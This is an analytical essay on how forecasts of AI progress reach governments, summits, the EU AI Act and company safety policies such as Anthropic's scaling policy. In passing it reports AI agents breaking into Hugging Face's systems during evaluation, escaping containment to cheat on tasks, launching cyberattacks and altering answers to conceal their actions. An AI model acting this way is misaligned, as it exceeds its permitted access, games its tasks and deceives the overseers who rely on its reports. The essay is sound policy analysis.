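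The *International AI Safety Report* should also consider the IPCC's practice of publishing reviewers' comments along with the authors' replies. Its account of the review process does not commit its writers to this. Publishing the comments on the forecasting section alone would show whether a company or a government nominee had persuaded the writers to soften a number.

### The same experts in several places

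The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists six of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD scenarios as senior advisers (Heintz, Jennings, Leavy, Ramchurn, Russell and Soto), and a seventh, Bengio, chaired it. An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat, and the ninth, Hiroshi Ishiguro, has no obvious link to the report.

The same four scenarios appear in an OECD paper and in the *International AI Safety Report*, and most of the experts interviewed for the OECD paper were also advising on the report. Bengio and colleagues disclose that they worked with the OECD on the scenarios, but they do not point out how far the two groups of people overlap. A minister who sees the scenarios in both documents might therefore think that the two organisations had reached the same conclusion independently.

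The report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report* either, even apart from their shared members. It cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that AI reached gold-medal standard in mathematics earlier than many experts had predicted. A government that reads both reports is therefore relying on a single source for these points.

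Some overlap in membership is hard to avoid because few people know the field well enough to assess it, and those who serve on several bodies can keep them from contradicting each other by accident. The UN panel brings in researchers from countries that had little part in the earlier work, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda. Secretariats should still trace each forecast to the people who made it and count it only once.

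### Keeping a yearly report current

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year. With the UN panel's more recent doubling time of 4.6 months, it grows about sixfold. A figure that was correct when published will therefore be badly out of date by the next annual report.

Bengio's team finished writing the first full edition of its report in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier systems on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note to the front of the report warning that progress might be faster than the text suggested.

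The team's longer-term solution was to publish Key Updates between the full editions. These are shorter and narrower than a full edition, so the team can publish them sooner. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, a month later, covered technical safeguards and risk management. But the first still came almost nine months after the January report, long enough for task lengths to more than double even at the slower rate.

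Between updates, an official could work out a rough current figure if the writers printed the date of each measurement beside the doubling times.

The equivalent at the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the thematic brief. The General Assembly allowed for these briefs in the panel's founding resolution, and the panel plans to use them for emerging or fast-moving issues. In July it suggested subjects including child safety, the environment and financial markets. For its first brief, it instead chose a breach that happened during the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

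The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released an advance unedited version of the brief on 21 September, eight months before the next Global Dialogue. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio lists three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in the breach.

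The brief presents the evidence from the breach separately from its discussion of what more capable agents might do, a distinction the July report made less carefully. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, which is a fair description of what one incident can show. Parts of the press release are less restrained. It warns that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and a delegate could easily remember that phrase and forget that the panel had made no prediction.

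A narrower forecast would have been easier for delegates to check. The panel could have asked its 40 members how likely another AI agent was to break into an outside organisation's systems before the Dialogue meets in May 2027, and published the range of answers. By the time they arrived in New York, delegates would know whether such a break-in had happened.

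## Presenting forecasts to ministers and diplomats

In September 2025, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that if past trends continued, some AIs could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "in as little as five years, maybe 10 years". The quotation comes from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to figures from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, reported in Head Topics. But no declaration from an AI summit has repeated a forecast like Bengio's. Governments have agreed that AI could be dangerous and that they should act quickly, without saying how likely the danger is or when it might arrive.

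### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

For the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science prepared the first version of its scenarios for 2030. In three of the five scenarios, AI scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for capability. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warns that they "are not predictions" and that experts wrote and reviewed them quickly to be ready for the summit. The office left out largely benign futures because it wanted policymakers to test their ideas against difficult cases. That makes sense for a stress test, but a minister who reads about five troubled futures may conclude that trouble is likely. Members of the public who discussed the scenarios with the office found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

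Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. They warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and said the models' capabilities were "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign this as easily as one that put it at 50%. A declaration that included a forecast date would have been harder to sign, partly because voters could later ask what their government had done before then.

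Ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 had just received the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, which said that progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. In their joint statement, they named abilities that could pose severe risks, such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They did not estimate when any AI system would have these abilities.

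The first full edition of the report, which projected that training compute would grow 10,000-fold by 2030, came out just before the Paris summit of February 2025. The summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI dealt with access, jobs and energy use. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

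A year later, before the New Delhi summit, Bengio told an interviewer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he still did not expect the summit to produce treaties, but thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. The New Delhi declaration again focused on access, skills and economic growth. It did not include the estimates of a sudden acceleration that Bengio's team had published in their report earlier that month, though officials may have used them in private conversations.

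### How a doubling time became "do not wait"

The UN scientific panel's July 2026 report included an easily quoted figure, a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks.

Three accounts of the report came out on the same day, and each lost something different:

| Account | Rate of doubling | Limited to software | Condition that the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's report | Four to seven months | Yes, for the measured trend | Yes |
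| UN News | Left out | Yes | Left out |
| Reuters | Four to seven months | Left out | Weakened to "potentially" |
| Guterres's remarks | Left out | Left out | Left out |

UN News reported in *‘The science is here’* that AI agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". This presents the panel's conditional projection as certain, though the mention of programmers at least makes clear what kind of work the panel had in mind.

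The Reuters story, which Pakistan's Express Tribune carried, replaced task length with "task complexity", which has no unit. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that difficulty hardly changes when a system moves from 5-minute tasks to 10-minute ones, even though the length doubles.

In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres used no figures. He drew "a single lesson" from the report: the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have. He was free to recommend action, although the panel is not, and he told governments "Do not wait". He left the findings to the panel's co-chairs, who spoke after him.

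The UN News sentence is the most misleading of the three because a reader cannot tell that the claim depended on a trend. Guterres said nothing false, but a minister who heard only his speech would know that the matter was urgent but not how urgent.

The panel could make its findings harder to distort by writing the short version itself, since journalists in a hurry would probably copy it whole. For example, it could write, "The software tasks AI can complete are doubling in length every four to seven months, and nobody knows how long this will last."

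Delegates to the Global Dialogue in Geneva had little time to read the report, so the summaries probably mattered more to many of them than the full text. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

The format made it hard for a forecast to reach the co-chairs' summary. The programme had a plenary on science, listed as *Setting the Scene*, and breakout discussions, up to two at a time. A United Nations planning note suggested that members of the scientific panel or other experts might open the breakouts with brief remarks. A moderated discussion and statements from governments and others would follow, and the co-chairs would then consider any useful points for their summary. A forecast therefore had to interest a speaker, then the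 other participants and finally the co-chairs. If it had an even chance at each stage, one forecast in eight would reach the summary, which governments did not have to agree to.

### From "five years, maybe 10" to "imminent"

Bengio qualified his 2025 forecast to the Security Council in several ways. He said that nobody knew how fast AI would advance. His figure of "as little as" five years was the early end of a range and depended on trends continuing. He also asked governments to plan for the possibility that humans could permanently lose control of AI, even if the probability was small.

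South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, who was chairing the meeting, spoke shortly afterwards. He said that AI "may soon be able to judge and decide for itself like a human being". He repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a cute tiger cub, and added that it might grow into a predator or into a companion like Derpy, from the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. The comparison is memorable and conveys the uncertainty fairly, but it gives no timetable. Lee had presumably prepared his speech in advance, so he was not summarising Bengio. But a diplomat taking notes would have heard both "five years, maybe 10" and "soon" within the hour, and "soon" is easier to put in a cable home.

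A year later, Bengio addressed the Council again and gave no date. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. By then he could describe incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide what they had done.

These incidents are good evidence that the dangers are real, but weaker evidence that something much worse is imminent. That claim is still a forecast, and nobody can check it because it has no time limit. Bengio acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated" and based his argument on how severe the risks were. A Reuters report in The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), quoted "real and imminent" but not the acknowledgement.

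Dropping the date was probably sensible for persuading the Council, because delegates can dispute a date more easily than an attack that has already happened. The 2025 forecast was more useful for planning, because a foreign ministry could see from it roughly which years to prepare for.

### Company heads as forecasters

Three company heads spoke at the same Council meeting on 23 September 2026: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked that summer. Amodei said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and about capabilities advancing faster than developers' ability to control them, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman said that "we could lose control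 of the future to AI" but also warned against "blind optimism" and "doomerism", as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports.

In press reports of their warnings, neither man gave a date or a probability, and "could" can mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two.

Company heads have seen models that nobody outside their companies has tested, so they are better placed than most experts to predict what AI will be able to do in the next six months. They have less of an advantage in predicting what will happen in ten years, or how governments and criminals will respond.

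AI company leaders who warn of risks also have something to gain. Warnings attract attention and can make a product sound powerful to investors, and strict rules may suit companies that can afford to comply with them. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing the risks he had just described. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei both promised to slow down if they saw a threat, but that both companies had released new models in the week or so since calling for a slower pace. The releases are consistent with the promise if the companies judged those models safe, but outsiders have to take that judgement largely on trust.

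Financial interest pushes companies in different directions. Delangue, whose company Hugging Face distributes freely downloadable models, told the Council that the world needed open-source AI "more than ever". During the attack, Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, which supported his case. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favour continued rapid development, as Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes. All three men's views suit their businesses, so an official who dismissed everyone with a financial interest would have to ignore reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones.

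An official can judge a company head's warning better by asking how often company heads would give the same warning if the danger were small. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that companies will soon lose control of a powerful system. If company heads would warn about this 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, the warning should raise the official's estimate only to 14%. If they would warn only 20% of the time when the danger was not real, because a false warning might lose them customers or bring unwanted rules, the estimate should rise to 33%.

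Bengio told the Council that he understood why many people suspected a "marketing stunt", but that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. Their confirmation answers the suspicion about the incidents, but independent experts cannot confirm a forecast in the same way.

He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, arguing that the companies chose it. If he is right, a company head who predicts rapid progress is partly describing the company's own plans. Officials should ask what the company would do to make the forecast come true and what would persuade it to stop.

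Governments could also test how much company heads know. Before each major release, a company could give a national AI safety institute a sealed prediction of the model's scores on tests the institute runs. Within a year or two, officials would have a record for each company. If a company regularly overestimated its next model, its chief executive's predictions for the end of the decade would deserve less attention.

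### Governments that reject the urgency

The day before the Council meeting, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He predicted that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and gave this as a reason not to stifle it. Altman warned the Council about "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray". The two men expected changes on a similar scale but wanted different policies, so a better forecast of AI's capabilities would not have settled their disagreement.

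Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). He concluded that each country should build its own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. Guterres had started from nearly the same premise in July, when he said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," but he concluded that governments should hurry.

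Kratsios is right that detailed technical rules can become outdated before they take effect. His argument is less convincing against the measures that speakers proposed to the Council, such as common tests for models and a system for reporting serious incidents. Governments can take these steps without fully understanding AI, and would understand it better as a result. The US government seemed to accept part of this, because it was in talks with China that same week about a notification system for serious AI incidents.

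The other large powers wanted more. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border emergency responses. France wanted an international framework, and Britain said it would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

The Council has been hearing such warnings for more than three years. The UK organised its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that at the first meeting, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. China's position has changed little since then. The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but has since moved away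 from joint rules, even as the warnings have grown more alarming. A change of president explains this shift better than any change in the forecasts.

Members of the UN Security Council have struggled to speak jointly on AI. According to Pytlak's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, only four of the 15 issued a joint statement on it at the end of 2025. The title of a 2026 paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Aware but Unwired*, fairly describes the Council's position.

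### What survived at Bridgetown

Guterres made two different requests at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, which explains why news reports of it disagreed. In his speech, he asked states to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close, he told reporters that "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown" for states to "begin discussions" on one, dpa-AFX reported. That call, which he read out for the summit, did not include the one-year deadline.

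The warnings about the future became milder in the same way. In the opening speech, Guterres said that some of AI's pioneers and creators had raised the alarm about possible existential risks, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026). He added that the world had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously. At the close, he repeated the point about responsibility and said that the aim was not to "stop innovation or spread fear". He said a framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to put these into practice. None of the six depends on a particular forecast, which probably makes them easier to support.

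Guterres also reduced the UN panel's July report to a single finding, that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities" (quoted in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). This fairly summarizes much of the report, but it compares two speeds without giving either, so it would be just as true with a doubling time of four months or four years.

| Gathering | What forecasters had supplied | What came out | Date, probability or human-level AI in the agreed text |
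|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Five British scenarios for 2030 | Declaration | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | Ministerial statement | None |
| Paris, February 2025 | Compute growing 10,000-fold by 2030 | Statement, without the US or UK | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Four scenarios, and a 20% or 8% chance of acceleration | Declaration | None |
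| Geneva, July 2026 | Software tasks doubling in length every four to seven months | Co-chairs' summary | No agreed text |
| Security Council, September 2026 | "Real and imminent" dangers | Speeches | No agreed text reported |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | Warnings of existential risk | Call to begin talks | None in the call as Guterres read it out |

Smaller groups of governments have gone further. Norway and Finland issued a call to control the most advanced models, and 32 states and the European Commission have signed it. President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. A group of willing signatories can use stronger language because it doesn't need US agreement, but it leaves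 out the country where many of the leading developers are based.

### Future dangers and present needs

Many developing countries and civil society groups object that talk of superintelligence distracts from people whom AI is already harming and from countries that can hardly use it. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint to the British prime minister in an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories argued that the summit focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks and shut out the workers and communities AI affected most. They also objected that the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules.

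The computer scientist Yejin Choi argued for access to AI at the Security Council in 2025, immediately after Bengio spoke about human-level AI. She said that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English, and that a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced ones. She asked governments to fund smaller models, shared computing and data in many languages. At Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, warned that inequality would grow if a few wealthy regions kept control of AI, and called for investment in local infrastructure and training, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

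The usual reply is that poorer countries would also suffer if advanced AI went wrong, and would be less able to defend themselves. Gill told reporters before Bridgetown that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to digital incidents, while low-income countries have six. A new team could handle ordinary fraud this year and an attack by an AI agent later. Mottley treated control over advanced AI as part of the same demand as access to it. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an "off switch" for the company's models in an emergency.

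This reply works well for incident response but less well for other spending. Testing whether a model can escape human control doesn't show whether it gives safe medical advice in Swahili. A small ministry with one AI specialist has to choose between the two, and medical advice is probably the better choice because no other government is likely to check it. Countries with large testing institutes could work on loss of control and share their results.

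Access and inclusion were central in Paris and New Delhi, and no summit text mentions human-level AI, so the agreed texts do not support the claim that superintelligence has displaced other topics. The UN panel's first thematic brief was about loss of control, but its second, published the day before Bridgetown, was about helping countries evaluate AI in their own languages and cultures.

The objection is stronger for research and attention. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* left out bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on emerging risks, and headlines from the Security Council focused on company heads, whose warnings were mostly about the future. Nobody has shown how much money or official time also shifted toward these concerns.

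Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread more quickly, especially in poorer countries. Microsoft would profit from faster adoption, though many governments in those countries also want it. They would be buying systems that richer countries have struggled to test, so they have good reason to ask for test results before signing contracts.

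## Turning forecasts into rules and company commitments

Several rules for AI companies depend on forecasts, although no summit declaration contains one. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models were trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Many companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous capability. An EU code of practice also calls for companies to predict when their models will become more dangerous.

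### The EU's line at 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider then has to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and officials do not have to agree on what makes a model dangerous. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that training compute is correlated with capability and risk, and is easier to measure than other inputs to AI development. The compute threshold still depends on a forecast that, until the law changes, the models above it will be the ones worth checking. In July 2025, all of the most advanced models were above the threshold, according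 to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

The threshold will capture many more models as developers use more compute. Suppose a developer's largest model used 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. If the developer uses five times as much compute each year, it will cross the threshold after log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. At fourfold growth, it would take 20 months.

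Kumar and Manning projected how many models will exceed such thresholds. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assigned 30% to 40% of that compute to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median projections, with 90% intervals in brackets.

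| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10²⁶ by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The Biden administration chose the 10²⁶ threshold for its AI Diffusion Framework, one of its final acts. The top row roughly forecasts the workload of the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The median projection adds about 32 models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The number the law covers could be lower, because some models will never reach the EU market, or higher, because companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties too.

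The projections have passed only a weak test. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data that included those years. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10²⁵, and the research group Epoch AI counted 24. That is better evidence because Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the fitting, although they set the size of that year's largest model to its actual value. Their data cover only notable models, which biases the medians downwards, so an office deciding how many staff to hire should pay attention to the upper end of the range.

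Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let developers get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, the past rate cited by the OECD team, developers could match today's models trained with 10²⁵ operations using 10²⁴ operations after 27 months. Benefiting from both trends, the developer in the example would match those models in about ten months with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, seven months before the threshold applied to it. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, which is not covered by a limit on training compute.

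The AI Office can move the threshold in either direction, as Kumar and Manning point out, but the right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. The Office would have to lower it by a factor of about 2.8 every year to keep covering models of the same capability, or raise it roughly four- or fivefold every year to keep the number of covered models steady.

A relative threshold would at least solve the workload problem. If a regulator covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year, and the regulator wouldn't need to predict how fast compute will grow. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after larger models appear, and a relative threshold would let later models of the same size go unchecked. It is probably better to keep an absolute threshold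 as a first filter and reduce the duties on models that tests show to be low-risk. This would require more testers, because the number of models above the threshold would keep growing.

### Promises that begin with "if"

A company can also tie a safeguard directly to what a model can do. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

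Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating the thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds. Governments from 27 nations agreed to develop shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

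The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at least four signatories apparently still had none.

Most frameworks use if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026), which published the first framework in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the example of a model whose knowledge of biology could help people make dangerous weapons. The company would have to introduce stronger protection against misuse and theft of such a model. Anthropic activated safeguards of this kind in May 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar thresholds for cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research in other companies' policies.

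A trigger of this kind needs no date. The promise applies in the same way whether the capability arrives in 2027 or 2040, so people who disagree about timelines can agree on it. But safeguards take time to build, and a company that begins only when a model reaches the trigger will finish too late. It needs an earlier warning level, and setting that level takes a forecast:

warning level = trigger level / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

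Suppose a company has promised stronger security, which takes 18 months to build, once its models can complete month-long software tasks (167 hours) with 80% success. The company has to start work when its models can manage 28-hour tasks if task length doubles every seven months, or about seven-hour tasks if it doubles every four months. Starting from METR's measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, models would reach 28 hours in about March 2028 at the slower rate, or seven hours in about October 2026 at the faster one. If the faster rate is right, a company relying on the slower one could therefore start 17 months too late without breaking its written promise to act at 167 hours.

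Anthropic ran into this problem. Its original policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" in its tests, a margin to allow for further growth in a model's scale. That margin lasts about 13 months if training compute grows fivefold a year, or eight months if better algorithms are also counted, at the OECD team's rate. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its page of policy updates that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

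In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush them. The reason is sensible, but AI can improve a lot in six months at its current pace. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow 1.8-fold between tests if it doubled every seven months, and 2.8-fold if it doubled every four.

Companies also find it hard to tell whether a model has reached a trigger. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The company therefore applies safeguards when it is unsure. This protects the public better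 than waiting for proof, although Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

### A duty to forecast

The EU has turned part of this hidden forecasting into an explicit task. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

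Under the chapter, companies divide each risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. They write the tiers themselves, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model can do. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The forecasting duty is in Measure 1.1, point (2)(c). For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The company must justify its estimates and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

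A useful estimate might read: "We see a 20% chance of a model above our current cyberattack tier by June 2027, and a 60% chance by June 2028, if our training compute keeps growing fourfold a year." But the code does not set a maximum width for time ranges, so a company could also write "one to four years", which would give the AI Office very little information.

Other parts of the chapter give the estimate some practical consequences. Companies must use their best efforts to gather information for it after releasing a model, and must review their frameworks at least once a year, looking 12 months ahead. If a company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the model's release. A company that forecasts rapid progress may therefore create expensive work for itself, which gives it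 a reason to choose a later date.

The AI Office has one way to challenge a company's forecasts. The code requires companies to include a safety margin for uncertainty in their risk assessments, and it gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what to account for. If a company had repeatedly reached new tiers earlier than it predicted, the Office could ask why its margin had not grown.

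The code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Some of them do not make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, so a company that declines to sign can show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

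No signatory appears to have published an estimate under the measure. A company must give the AI Office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. It has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, which would probably include the date it expects its next big advance. A sample framework from METR (2025) has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", which companies could use as a template.

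The AI Office could publish the combined estimates without naming companies. If ten companies reported on four risks each, it would have 40 estimates each round. The companies define their tiers differently, so an average of the predicted dates would mean little, but the Office could publish how often models passed a tier earlier or later than predicted. Other governments would then know whether AI companies tend to misjudge how fast their own models advance.

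### When the forecast is wrong

| Type of rule | What somebody has to predict | If danger comes later than predicted | If danger comes sooner than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | How much training compute a dangerous model needs | Harmless models carry unnecessary duties | Dangerous models stay below the line |
| Capability trigger | Whether the safeguard will be ready before the capability appears | The safeguard is ready early and costs money while it waits | The company has to pause, or proceed without the safeguard |
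| Duty to forecast | When the company will pass its next risk tier | The regulator prepares too early and can revise its plans | The regulator is caught unprepared, but has a record of the mistake |

A fixed threshold is the hardest of the three to correct because officials have to change a legal rule that companies have planned around. A trigger partly corrects itself, since a company will notice when a model approaches the capability in tests. Getting the duty to forecast wrong does the least harm, but the duty also protects people least because it only produces information that somebody still has to act on.

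Preparing too late for a trigger is usually much worse than preparing too early, so the median forecast is the wrong one to plan around. Suppose keeping a finished safeguard idle costs a company €1 million a month, and pausing a model because the safeguard isn't ready costs €20 million a month. Starting work a month earlier wastes €1 million if the safeguard would have been ready in time anyway, and saves €20 million if it would not. The expected waste and savings are equal when the chance of being late is 1 in 21, so the company should start early enough to reduce that chance to about 5%.

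This calculation holds only if the company really pauses. If it would release the model anyway and lose only €2 million a month from bad publicity, the costs balance at a 1 in 3 chance of being late, and the public would bear the rest of the risk. How early a company prepares therefore depends on whether its managers believe it will keep its promise to pause.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The original policy said its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

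Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons as its own commitment. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

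The reasons Anthropic gave were that its triggers had proved ambiguous, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. One executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop.

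Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but a footnote in version 2.0 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. After some initial alarm, they concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it would not honor. They also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

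Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust AI companies' safety promises at all.

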